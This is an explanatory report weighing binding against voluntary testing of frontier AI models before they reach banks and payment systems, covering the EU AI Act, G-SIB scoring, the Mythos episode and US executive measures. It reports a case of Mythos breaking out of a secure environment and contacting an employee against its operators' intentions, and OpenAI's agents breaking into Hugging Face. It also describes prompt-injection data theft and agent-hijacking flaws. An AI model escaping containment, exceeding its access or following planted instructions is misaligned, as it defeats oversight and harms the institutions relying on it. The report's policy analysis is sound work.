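# Binding versus voluntary evaluation of frontier AI models before they are offered to systemically important financial institutions

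## Frontier models, systemically important institutions and the meaning of "binding"

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Large banks, clearing houses and payment systems are adopting these models, and in most countries no official has to test one before its developer sells it to them. People disagree about whether the law should require such a test, and for which models. Some would leave testing to agreement between developers and governments. Others would require it for every frontier model, whoever the customer is. Others would regulate the bank that uses the model instead of the developer. A narrower proposal would make the test compulsory only for models that developers offer to institutions whose failure would seriously damage the wider financial system.

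### What a test of a frontier model covers

"Frontier" has no fixed technical meaning, so each law sets its own threshold. The European Union relies mainly on computing power. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 instead uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The two tests may cover different models, because a smaller model may be better at breaking into computers than a very large one.

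Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before customers can use it. The term covers exercises that answer quite different questions.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the measures meant to prevent misuse or unwanted actions work. These measures include filters that detect and block dangerous output. Anthropic said it was holding Mythos back from general release because it wanted to develop better safeguards first and try them out on a less dangerous model.

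Neither kind of test covers the finished system inside a bank, where staff have connected the model to customer records, internal code or payment instructions. The software researcher Simon Willison, whom Mint cites, warns of a "lethal trifecta" in AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf): access to private data, exposure to web pages or other material that strangers may have written, and the ability to send messages out. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction and send confidential data to whoever planted it. A developer can measure beforehand how readily a model follows such instructions, but only the bank knows which of the three elements are present in its own system.

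### How an institution becomes systemically important

Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and supervisors from the major economies, publishes a list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. It uses a method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks. The Committee's rulebook chapter *Global systemically important banks* bases a bank's score on the damage its failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is, so even a very well-run bank can be at the top of the list.

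The score is a weighted market share. For each indicator *k*, such as total exposures or payments activity, bank *i* receives

$$s_{ik} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

where *x* is the amount in euros and the sum runs over a sample made up of the world's 75 largest banks and a few additions. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the total: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness with other financial firms, substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services) and complexity. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 basis points for size, which adds 60 to its overall score. The cutoff is 130, so a bank with 1.3% of the total on every indicator would sit right at the line. Supervisors can add a bank that scores less, though the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

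In 2013 the Committee capped the substitutability category of its formula at 500 points, because the category was counting for more than intended at banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting. The cap matters for AI because it lowers the scores of banks whose importance lies in services that others cannot quickly replace, and a faulty or compromised system could do harm in those services even if no loan defaulted.

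The current list has the same 29 banks as a year earlier, according to Gandel's Reuters report of 25 November, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). Only JPMorgan Chase has the 2.5% capital buffer, and five banks, including HSBC and Bank of America, are one level below at 2%. The full table in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same release, includes eight American and five Chinese banks. It also shows a 3.5% bucket, which the authorities keep empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further.

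The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) gives four consequences of being listed: a higher capital buffer, a minimum of debt and equity that can absorb losses in a failure, planning for an orderly wind-down, and stricter supervisory expectations for risk management, data and internal controls. The first three deal with a bank running out of money, and only the fourth comes close to covering the software a bank buys.

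Systemically important institutions include financial market infrastructures as well as banks. These are the shared systems through which banks pay each other and settle trades. *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2023), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes five types: payment systems, central securities depositories, securities settlement systems, central counterparties and trade repositories. A central counterparty, or clearing house, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Traders then depend on it instead of on one another, so they all have to stop trading if it stops operating.

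In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators, may designate such a system as systemically important if its failure or disruption could spread serious liquidity or credit problems and threaten financial stability. The Federal Reserve lists eight designated utilities on a page last updated in 2015, and its page on the governing statute, *Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act*, gives the same number. They include CHIPS, which handles large dollar payments, and CLS Bank, which settles currency trades by releasing one side's payment only if the other side's goes through. The Bank of England instead sorts the British firms into central counterparties, securities depositories and recognised payment system operators, and also supervises some of the companies that supply those operators.

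A lawmaker who wanted to protect "systemically important institutions" would find several official lists rather than one. The 29 global banks would be easy to identify, but clearing houses, payment systems and banks that matter only within one country each have their own tests and authorities.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The EU AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", which is easily confused with the same term in financial law. There, it refers to the breakdown of a system. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea from the bank runs of the 1930s to the EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, where it means a risk of disruption in the financial system with potentially serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The risk is systemic because losses pass from one institution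 to the next.

In the EU AI Act, by contrast, systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The examples in the Act's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. A banking crisis would fit among them, but a model can be classified as posing systemic risk even if it has no bank customers.

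Hacker and colleagues object that the Act's systemic-risk rules may miss a modest model built deep into critical infrastructure, yet cover a huge model that hardly anyone relies on. They would look at how widely institutions share a model, since one flaw in a common component can affect all its users at once. Their argument is legal and conceptual, and they do not measure how many banks share a model. The recital does say that systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, but they reply that the Act's further criteria remain tied to the most advanced models. Their point holds for finance, because a threshold of training computation does not take into account who depends on the model.

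### How a model reaches a bank

The most direct way for a bank to use a model is through the developer's application programming interface (API). The bank contracts with the developer, and its software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's answer. The bank can also use the model through a cloud provider, which hosts it and bills for it. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview both ways, through its own API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, at $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

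A bank can also buy a model as part of another company's product, such as software for fraud detection, customer service or programming. The bank may not know which model the product uses, and the model's developer may not know that a bank is using it. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which a bank can download to run the model on its own machines. The bank then has full control over its copy, and there may be no sale.

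The difference between these routes matters for any proposal to attach a condition to "offering" a model to a bank. On the direct route, it is clear who makes the offer. With a cloud service, at least two parties could be considered to make it. With vendor software, the offer to the bank comes from a firm that did not build the model and may be unable to test it in depth. With open weights, the developer has made the same offer to everybody.

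### From voluntary to binding

Testing arrangements vary in how binding they are, and most of the disagreement is about how binding they should be. People on both sides of the debate nevertheless speak as if testing were either voluntary or mandatory.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | The developer, by its own methods | Nothing happens, and outsiders may never learn of it |
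| Published commitments | The developer, under its own published policy | Its reputation suffers, unless it has rewritten the policy first |
| Testing by agreement | A government institute, with whatever access the developer grants | The institute goes without |
| Duty to test and report | The developer, to a legal standard | A penalty |
| Duty to undergo outside testing | An official body or an approved third party | A penalty |
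| Power to refuse release | An official body, or testers on whose results it relies | The model may not lawfully go on sale |

The published policies in the second row are usually called safety frameworks. In them, a laboratory states which tests it runs and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belong in the third row, as government bodies that test frontier models under agreements with developers. The EU AI Act's duties on the makers of the most capable models belong in the fourth row.

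In this report, a requirement is binding if it is a legal duty backed by a penalty, or if an authority can refuse or halt the release. A duty to test and report is binding by this definition, but testing by agreement is not. A binding requirement does not necessarily prevent a model from being released after a bad result. A developer with a duty to test and report may find something alarming, report it in full and put the model on sale the next day without breaking that duty. The same is true of a duty to allow outside testing, unless the law also attaches a consequence to the result. A bad result is an obstacle in itself only when an authority has the power to refuse release.

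A "voluntary" evaluation can still involve pressure. A government that buys from a developer, regulates its customers or just calls its chief executive can obtain a lot from the developer without a statute, as one government did in the spring of 2026.

### The Mythos episode

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete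 control of the machine.

These were a company's claims about its own product. Outsiders could check some of them because the software's maintainers had already patched the flaws Anthropic described. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had known. UK AISI ran its own tests.

Anthropic gave access to a chosen group under the name Project Glasswing. Press accounts generally put the group at about 40 organisations, but that figure is imprecise. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, of which JPMorgan Chase was the only bank, and added "over 40" further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) likewise counted roughly 40 on top of the named partners. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the original group at roughly 50.

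In the week of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the heads of several big Wall Street banks to a meeting with Jay Powell, who chaired the Federal Reserve, about the flaws Mythos had exposed. A week later, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a report from the Financial Times. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic's caution but said she knew of no governance framework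 to deal with such things.

The fear was that anybody who obtained a model of this kind could find holes in banks' systems faster than the banks could close them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told reporters that most organisations would be unable to patch in time. The Irish Times reported that Morgan Stanley and BNY, as well as JPMorgan, were already working with Mythos. All three are on the FSB's list, yet no US law had required an official to test the model before the banks received it. Ted Pick, the head of Morgan Stanley, spoke more about improvements throughout the bank's infrastructure than about defence, which raises a separate worry about what a model might do once it is inside. Mint described a case in which Mythos had broken out of a secure digital environment and contacted an Anthropic employee, against the intentions of the people running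 it.

Europeans complained instead about a lack of access to Mythos. Executives at a large bank and a financial infrastructure group said in Washington that they had not been able to test it, and the banker thought it was too early to know whether the claims about it were true. Mint, citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people, reported that Bailey had asked Anthropic to brief the members of the FSB and that the company had agreed. Both organisations declined to comment. Anthropic had also agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, with no apparent legal duty to do so. This restriction on sale left companies and regulators outside the United States worried about unequal protection.

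Supervisors meanwhile turned to the firms they did have power over. On 29 April, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of the country's banks and insurers, warning that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" sharply shortened the time available to deal with a flaw. A partly redacted copy became public in July after an access request by Reuters. Stanciuc (2026) remarked in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that it is unusual for a regulator to name a product. The IMF warned that the new models could turn cyber risk into a macro-financial shock.

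On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the US government and others. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three tiers of access. Security teams apply to Anthropic for access.

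## The case for keeping evaluation voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing can cite the Mythos episode. Anthropic held the model back and gave it first to organisations that could repair the flaws it found, although no statute required either step. They can also cite the US executive order issued two months later, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

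### Why supporters prefer agreements to law

Tests of frontier models go out of date quickly. For example, once the best models can break into every practice network in a test, the test no longer shows which of them is more dangerous, and the tester has to build harder networks. A legislature cannot rewrite a statute at that pace, so a law that named a test would soon require developers to run an easy one. Critics reply that the law could impose the duty and let an agency revise the method. The June order already does this by directing officials to "develop and maintain" a benchmark without describing it.

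Supporters also expect developers to disclose more when nobody can punish them for what they reveal. A tester learns most from a model with its safeguards switched off, internal test logs and frank accounts of what went wrong. If the tester can also impose fines, all of this could become evidence against the developer, and its lawyers will advise it to hand over only what the law requires.

This worry has some basis even under a voluntary scheme. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that companies in the order's review may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave). But a voluntary scheme also lets developers share nothing, and the briefing lists refusals by major developers as a possible gap in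 coverage. Bank examiners obtain confidential records under legal compulsion, so candour does not always require a voluntary scheme.

Opponents of licensing argue that it would harm competition. An applicant needs lawyers, secure facilities and staff who can deal with officials, and it earns nothing from the model while it waits. Many of these costs are as high for a start-up as for Google, so they take a much larger share of the start-up's revenue. Critics of this argument answer that a law could exempt small developers, and that a voluntary process can favour large ones too. Stan (2026) observes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies are the ones that have read the American government's rules for reviewing models, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

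Banks have their own reason to want new models quickly, because a model that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first. Attackers may obtain a similar model from a developer beyond the reach of American or British law, so a compulsory wait could leave a bank's security team without the best tool when it most needs one. Project Glasswing supports this argument. Its first members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, though that count comes from Anthropic. Supporters of binding evaluation can reply that the argument favours fast tests and early access for defenders, and that a law could provide for both. Letting the developer decide who gets access also shut out some defenders, including European executives who complained in April that they had been unable to test Mythos.

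Fortune reported that the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all called the June order an important step, though OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their calls for tighter rules and pointed to their own recent pauses. Support for keeping testing voluntary now comes more from the administration and sceptics of regulation than from these two companies.

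### How a laboratory's safety framework works

A voluntary system relies first on the developer's own rules. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The three frameworks differ in vocabulary and detail but follow a similar basic sequence.

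The developer first sets thresholds for what a model must be able to do before it could contribute to a catastrophe. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattack, and for AI that speeds up AI research. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a large enough banking crisis would qualify. A model reaches the High level in cyber if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" for the same purpose.

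The developer then tests the model against these descriptions. OpenAI runs automated tests that it can easily repeat on each new version, and specialists can follow up with slower, deeper work. Google DeepMind sets an alert that should go off before a model reaches the threshold. It needs this margin because a model may improve between tests and users may get more out of it than its testers did.

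If the model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. It can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, checking who its users are and watching for suspicious accounts. It can also tighten security around the weights to guard against theft. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level.

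The company itself then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Afterwards the developer publishes an account of the tests and safeguards, usually called a system card or model card. Anthropic's rewritten policy adds periodic Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and the measures against them, and a public roadmap of its planned safety work.

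Reaching a threshold changes how much protection the developer's own policy requires before release, but it does not keep a model off the market. OpenAI's Astra is the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, and OpenAI released it.

Supporters regard the developer's control over these steps as a strength, because nobody else knows the model as well or can revise a threshold in a few weeks. That control also means one company writes the standard, runs the test, judges the result and earns money if the judgement is favourable. The company can also change the policy, as Anthropic did in February when it loosened its earlier pledge to pause.

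Most risk management by AI companies worldwide is voluntary, according to the International AI Safety Report, which *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* cites. Tam, in *United States*, an overview for the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes one exception: California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. Developers there still set their own thresholds.

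### Testing by agreement with CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, provides a second opinion on a model if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Google, Microsoft and xAI also had testing agreements before the June order, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine. CAISI tests for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

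UK AISI belongs to the British government's technology department and has no statutory power to demand a model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with the government in 2025, and Google DeepMind agreed to a closer research partnership with the institute that December.

The access varies between exercises and can go well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI gave an example in September 2025, when it described its work with the two institutes. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a hijack of the AI itself could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI worked on safeguards against biological misuse, with access to unreleased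 prototypes and to versions of models that lacked the usual refusals.

This case supports the argument about candour. OpenAI let outsiders attack a product, fixed the flaws they found and published an embarrassing result. The flaw also matters to banks, since a thief would want access to an employee's logged-in session. But the account comes from OpenAI itself and concerns tests it chose to disclose.

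The two institutes publish their test results unevenly. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but nothing obliged them to do the same for later models. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or include all frontier developers. UK AISI does not certify models as safe. A bank may learn that government experts have tested a model without learning how long they had, what they found or what the developer changed as a result.

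The institutes also depend on developers' continued goodwill. *New AI Executive Order*, a guide for developers from the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the June order as building partly on CAISI's recently expanded agreements and questions how strong a regime without binding commitments will be.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed the voluntary vetting order less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy, which he feared would weaken America's lead in technology, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. The rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),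 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Section 3 of the order gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the testing scheme. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the secretary of homeland security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to create a voluntary framework for developers whose models might exceed that threshold.

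A developer that takes part would go through the following steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The developer cannot work this out alone, because the benchmark is classified. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
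3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before general release. If a large bank were one of those partners, officials would have had a chance to examine the model first. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, with no minimum, and attaches no consequence to an alarming result. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so a model that hacks poorly but gives unreliable answers about a bank's liquidity would not be covered.

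The Treasury has a larger role than one might expect in an order about hacking. Besides its part in section 3, it had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with the voluntary cooperation of AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks reported flaws and helps prioritize the release of patches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget. The Treasury is not among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about whether a model is covered. The order mentions banks only once, when it groups community banks with rural hospitals and local utilities as operators that may need help to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

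Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot treat section 3 as legal authority for a licence, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give departments and agencies, so the order does not reduce bank supervisors' authority over banks.

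### The August framework and what a bank can learn from a test

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August. The next day officials went through the text with selected companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft attended. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that only a select group would know the details. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

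Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that, according to these people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the framework limits which employees may use the model and requires it to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release, which makes the results more relevant to later customers.

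The framework excludes open models, which matters for any bank that runs one on its own machines. It will probably also exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

A month later, the participants seemed unsure of the rules. Officials had not let them scan or photograph the final text, so the companies were relying largely on memory, according to Axios. One of its sources described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Its sources also said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review the models.

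The framework also did not cover public reporting of incidents that advanced models cause before release. This gap had become visible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An institution that depends on a company damaged in this way might learn the cause only if one of the companies involved chose to disclose it.

A bank can learn very little from a test under this scheme. The order lets officials share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention customers. The benchmark is classified, the framework is secret, and access comes with nondisclosure requirements. The bank could ask the developer whether the government reviewed the model, but it could not independently check the answer or find out what the review covered.

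A bank has a few indirect sources of information about a model. The developer's system card may describe similar tests. The Treasury's clearinghouse can tell a bank about flaws in the software it runs, which is useful for defence but doesn't cover how the model behaves. A bank that becomes a trusted partner can run its own tests before most other customers. However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could.

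Supporters can fairly reply that detailed results would help attackers, particularly if they showed which kinds of target a model breaks into most easily. This justifies keeping the test questions and the worst findings secret. It is a weaker reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the fact that a review took place.

### The White House Accord of 29 September

The next voluntary measure moved the work back to the companies. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which sells models to banks through its cloud service, did not sign.

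Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
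- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Bankers will recognise the design, because supervisors have long expected banks to separate the people who take risks from those who check the risks, and both from the auditors who check their work. But a bank's supervisor can examine whether the system works and penalise the bank if it does not. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted, though, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

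The outside auditor is the most substantial addition to what the developers already did. But the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak filter that works as designed could pass. The Accord also does not make release depend on the auditor's findings. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both report a clean audit after quite different examinations.

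Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her question is a fair one about any auditor that the audited company chooses and pays.

The administration has since added dates to the Accord. Its officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Most of the Accord was therefore still a plan in early December, but the dates will make it possible to check which companies have kept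 to it if they publish enough.

The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a change of direction. In June the president set up government scrutiny of models before release, and in September he endorsed what the firm's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) calls corporate "self-policing". The Accord leaves the June order legally in place. A developer could take part in the government's review and also hire an auditor, or do neither without breaking a federal rule on testing.

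Other governments have turned to pledges. In November, Canada, France and several other countries joined ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", under which the companies will permit some independent testing. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories also plan a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format to make models easier to compare. This would give a bank more information than the American framework does. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the content but told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that such statements fail unless regulators follow them up.

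### Gatekeeping without a licence

Some supporters of voluntary testing worry that it will not stay voluntary. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, supported the June order because the order rejects mandatory licensing, lets developers decide whether to engage before release and emphasises defence. But the center's director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) that a review based on classified benchmarks and federal determinations could become a "de facto gatekeeping regime". He feared that such a regime would favour incumbents, slow innovation or give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

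Evaluation could become nearly mandatory in practice without any change in the law. A commentator on Mondaq expects this because a developer that skips the review may attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Customers can add to the pressure. A contributor to CPO Magazine observed that voluntary standards gain force when buyers, auditors, insurers and regulators start to expect them. If large banks began to ask every developer whether its model had been through the government's review, a developer that wanted their business would find it hard to refuse one.

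The institutional framework for such a regime already exists. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but says its institutional architecture is significant. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the order's framework could be a basis for more substantial federal oversight, and advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

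The government has also shown that it can restrict a model without a licensing law. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to a White House request not to distribute Mythos more widely. By July, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply with the order.

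Supporters of a binding rule can also cite Stout's warning. Under informal gatekeeping, a developer does not know the criteria, and section 5 of the order gives it no enforceable right if officials treat it unfairly or take longer than 30 days. A statute could require published criteria, set a deadline and allow an appeal. This would answer the complaint about secrecy, and perhaps part of the complaint about incumbents. It would do less to address Stout's concern about future administrations, because an agency that could legally refuse release would have more leverage over developers than one that can only ask.

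## The case for binding evaluation of every frontier model

*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April 2026 essay in Just Security, took Anthropic's restraint with Mythos as a warning, because the next company might choose to release a model with the same capabilities quickly and broadly. People who share this worry want the law to require an evaluation of every frontier model before release, whoever its customers are. Most also want someone outside the company to have the power to stop a release.

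### The argument and its premises

Supporters of binding evaluation argue that a developer keeps the profit from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. A developer that delays a release on its own loses ground to competitors, and only a rule that applies to every developer removes this disadvantage. Supporters also argue that a testing requirement does little unless someone has the power to act on a bad result.

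Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a developer could spend one more month testing a model. Let *g* be the profit it would lose by waiting, and *u* what its customers would lose. Let *p* be the chance that the extra month would avert a disaster, *H* the total damage from that disaster, and *s* the share of the damage that the developer itself would bear. A developer that looks only at its own accounts will wait if

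$$p\,s\,H > g$$

but society as a whole gains from the wait if

$$p\,H > g + u$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's wait for extra tests would cost the developer $300 million and its customers $200 million, and that the tests have a 1% chance of averting a $100 billion loss. Waiting would save $1 billion on average, twice what it costs. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, waiting would save it $100 million on average and cost it $300 million, so it would release the model without waiting.

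For a large enough disaster, *s* has to be small, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Nobody has reliable figures for *p* or *H*. The customers' loss *u* may be large, since banks' security teams wanted Mythos quickly to find flaws in their own systems. Liability law and a developer's fear for its reputation raise *s*, so they could narrow the gap without any official test.

The claim about competition is empirical too. Two developers with similar models ready for sale may both prefer waiting to rushing, but if one waits alone, the other signs up its customers. If that loss is big enough, each will release early whatever it expects the other to do, and both will be worse off than if they had both waited. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, thinks this is happening. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen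 KI-Angriffen*, she said that global competition was putting some companies under pressure and that they clearly might market products they had not tested enough.

That is the judgement of an official who enforces the rules, and she did not quantify the harm from waiting. Anthropic did hold Mythos back, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some of their work this year. But a company that is well ahead loses less by holding back. *After Mythos*, an article by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites experts who expect competitors and openly published models to match the most worrying capabilities of Mythos relatively soon.

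The claim that a common rule would remove the penalty rests mostly on logic. If every developer has to pass the same evaluation, none of them loses customers to a competitor that skipped it. A pact among the developers could do the same, but any of them could leave it. However, the rule works only among companies that the law can reach, and if reviews take different lengths of time, developers may race to be first in the queue. It can also do little about a model that is already public. Just Security points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw them. It adds that capabilities also spread through published research and through distillation, which means training one company's model on the output of another's.

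The usefulness of a test without a veto depends on who sees the result. If banks could see a poor result, they might refuse to buy the model, and insurers might charge more to insure it. Under the American framework, they cannot see it. Customers' caution also would not protect a bank from an attacker using a model that the bank never bought. This is the main reason for binding evaluation to cover every frontier model rather than only those offered to banks.

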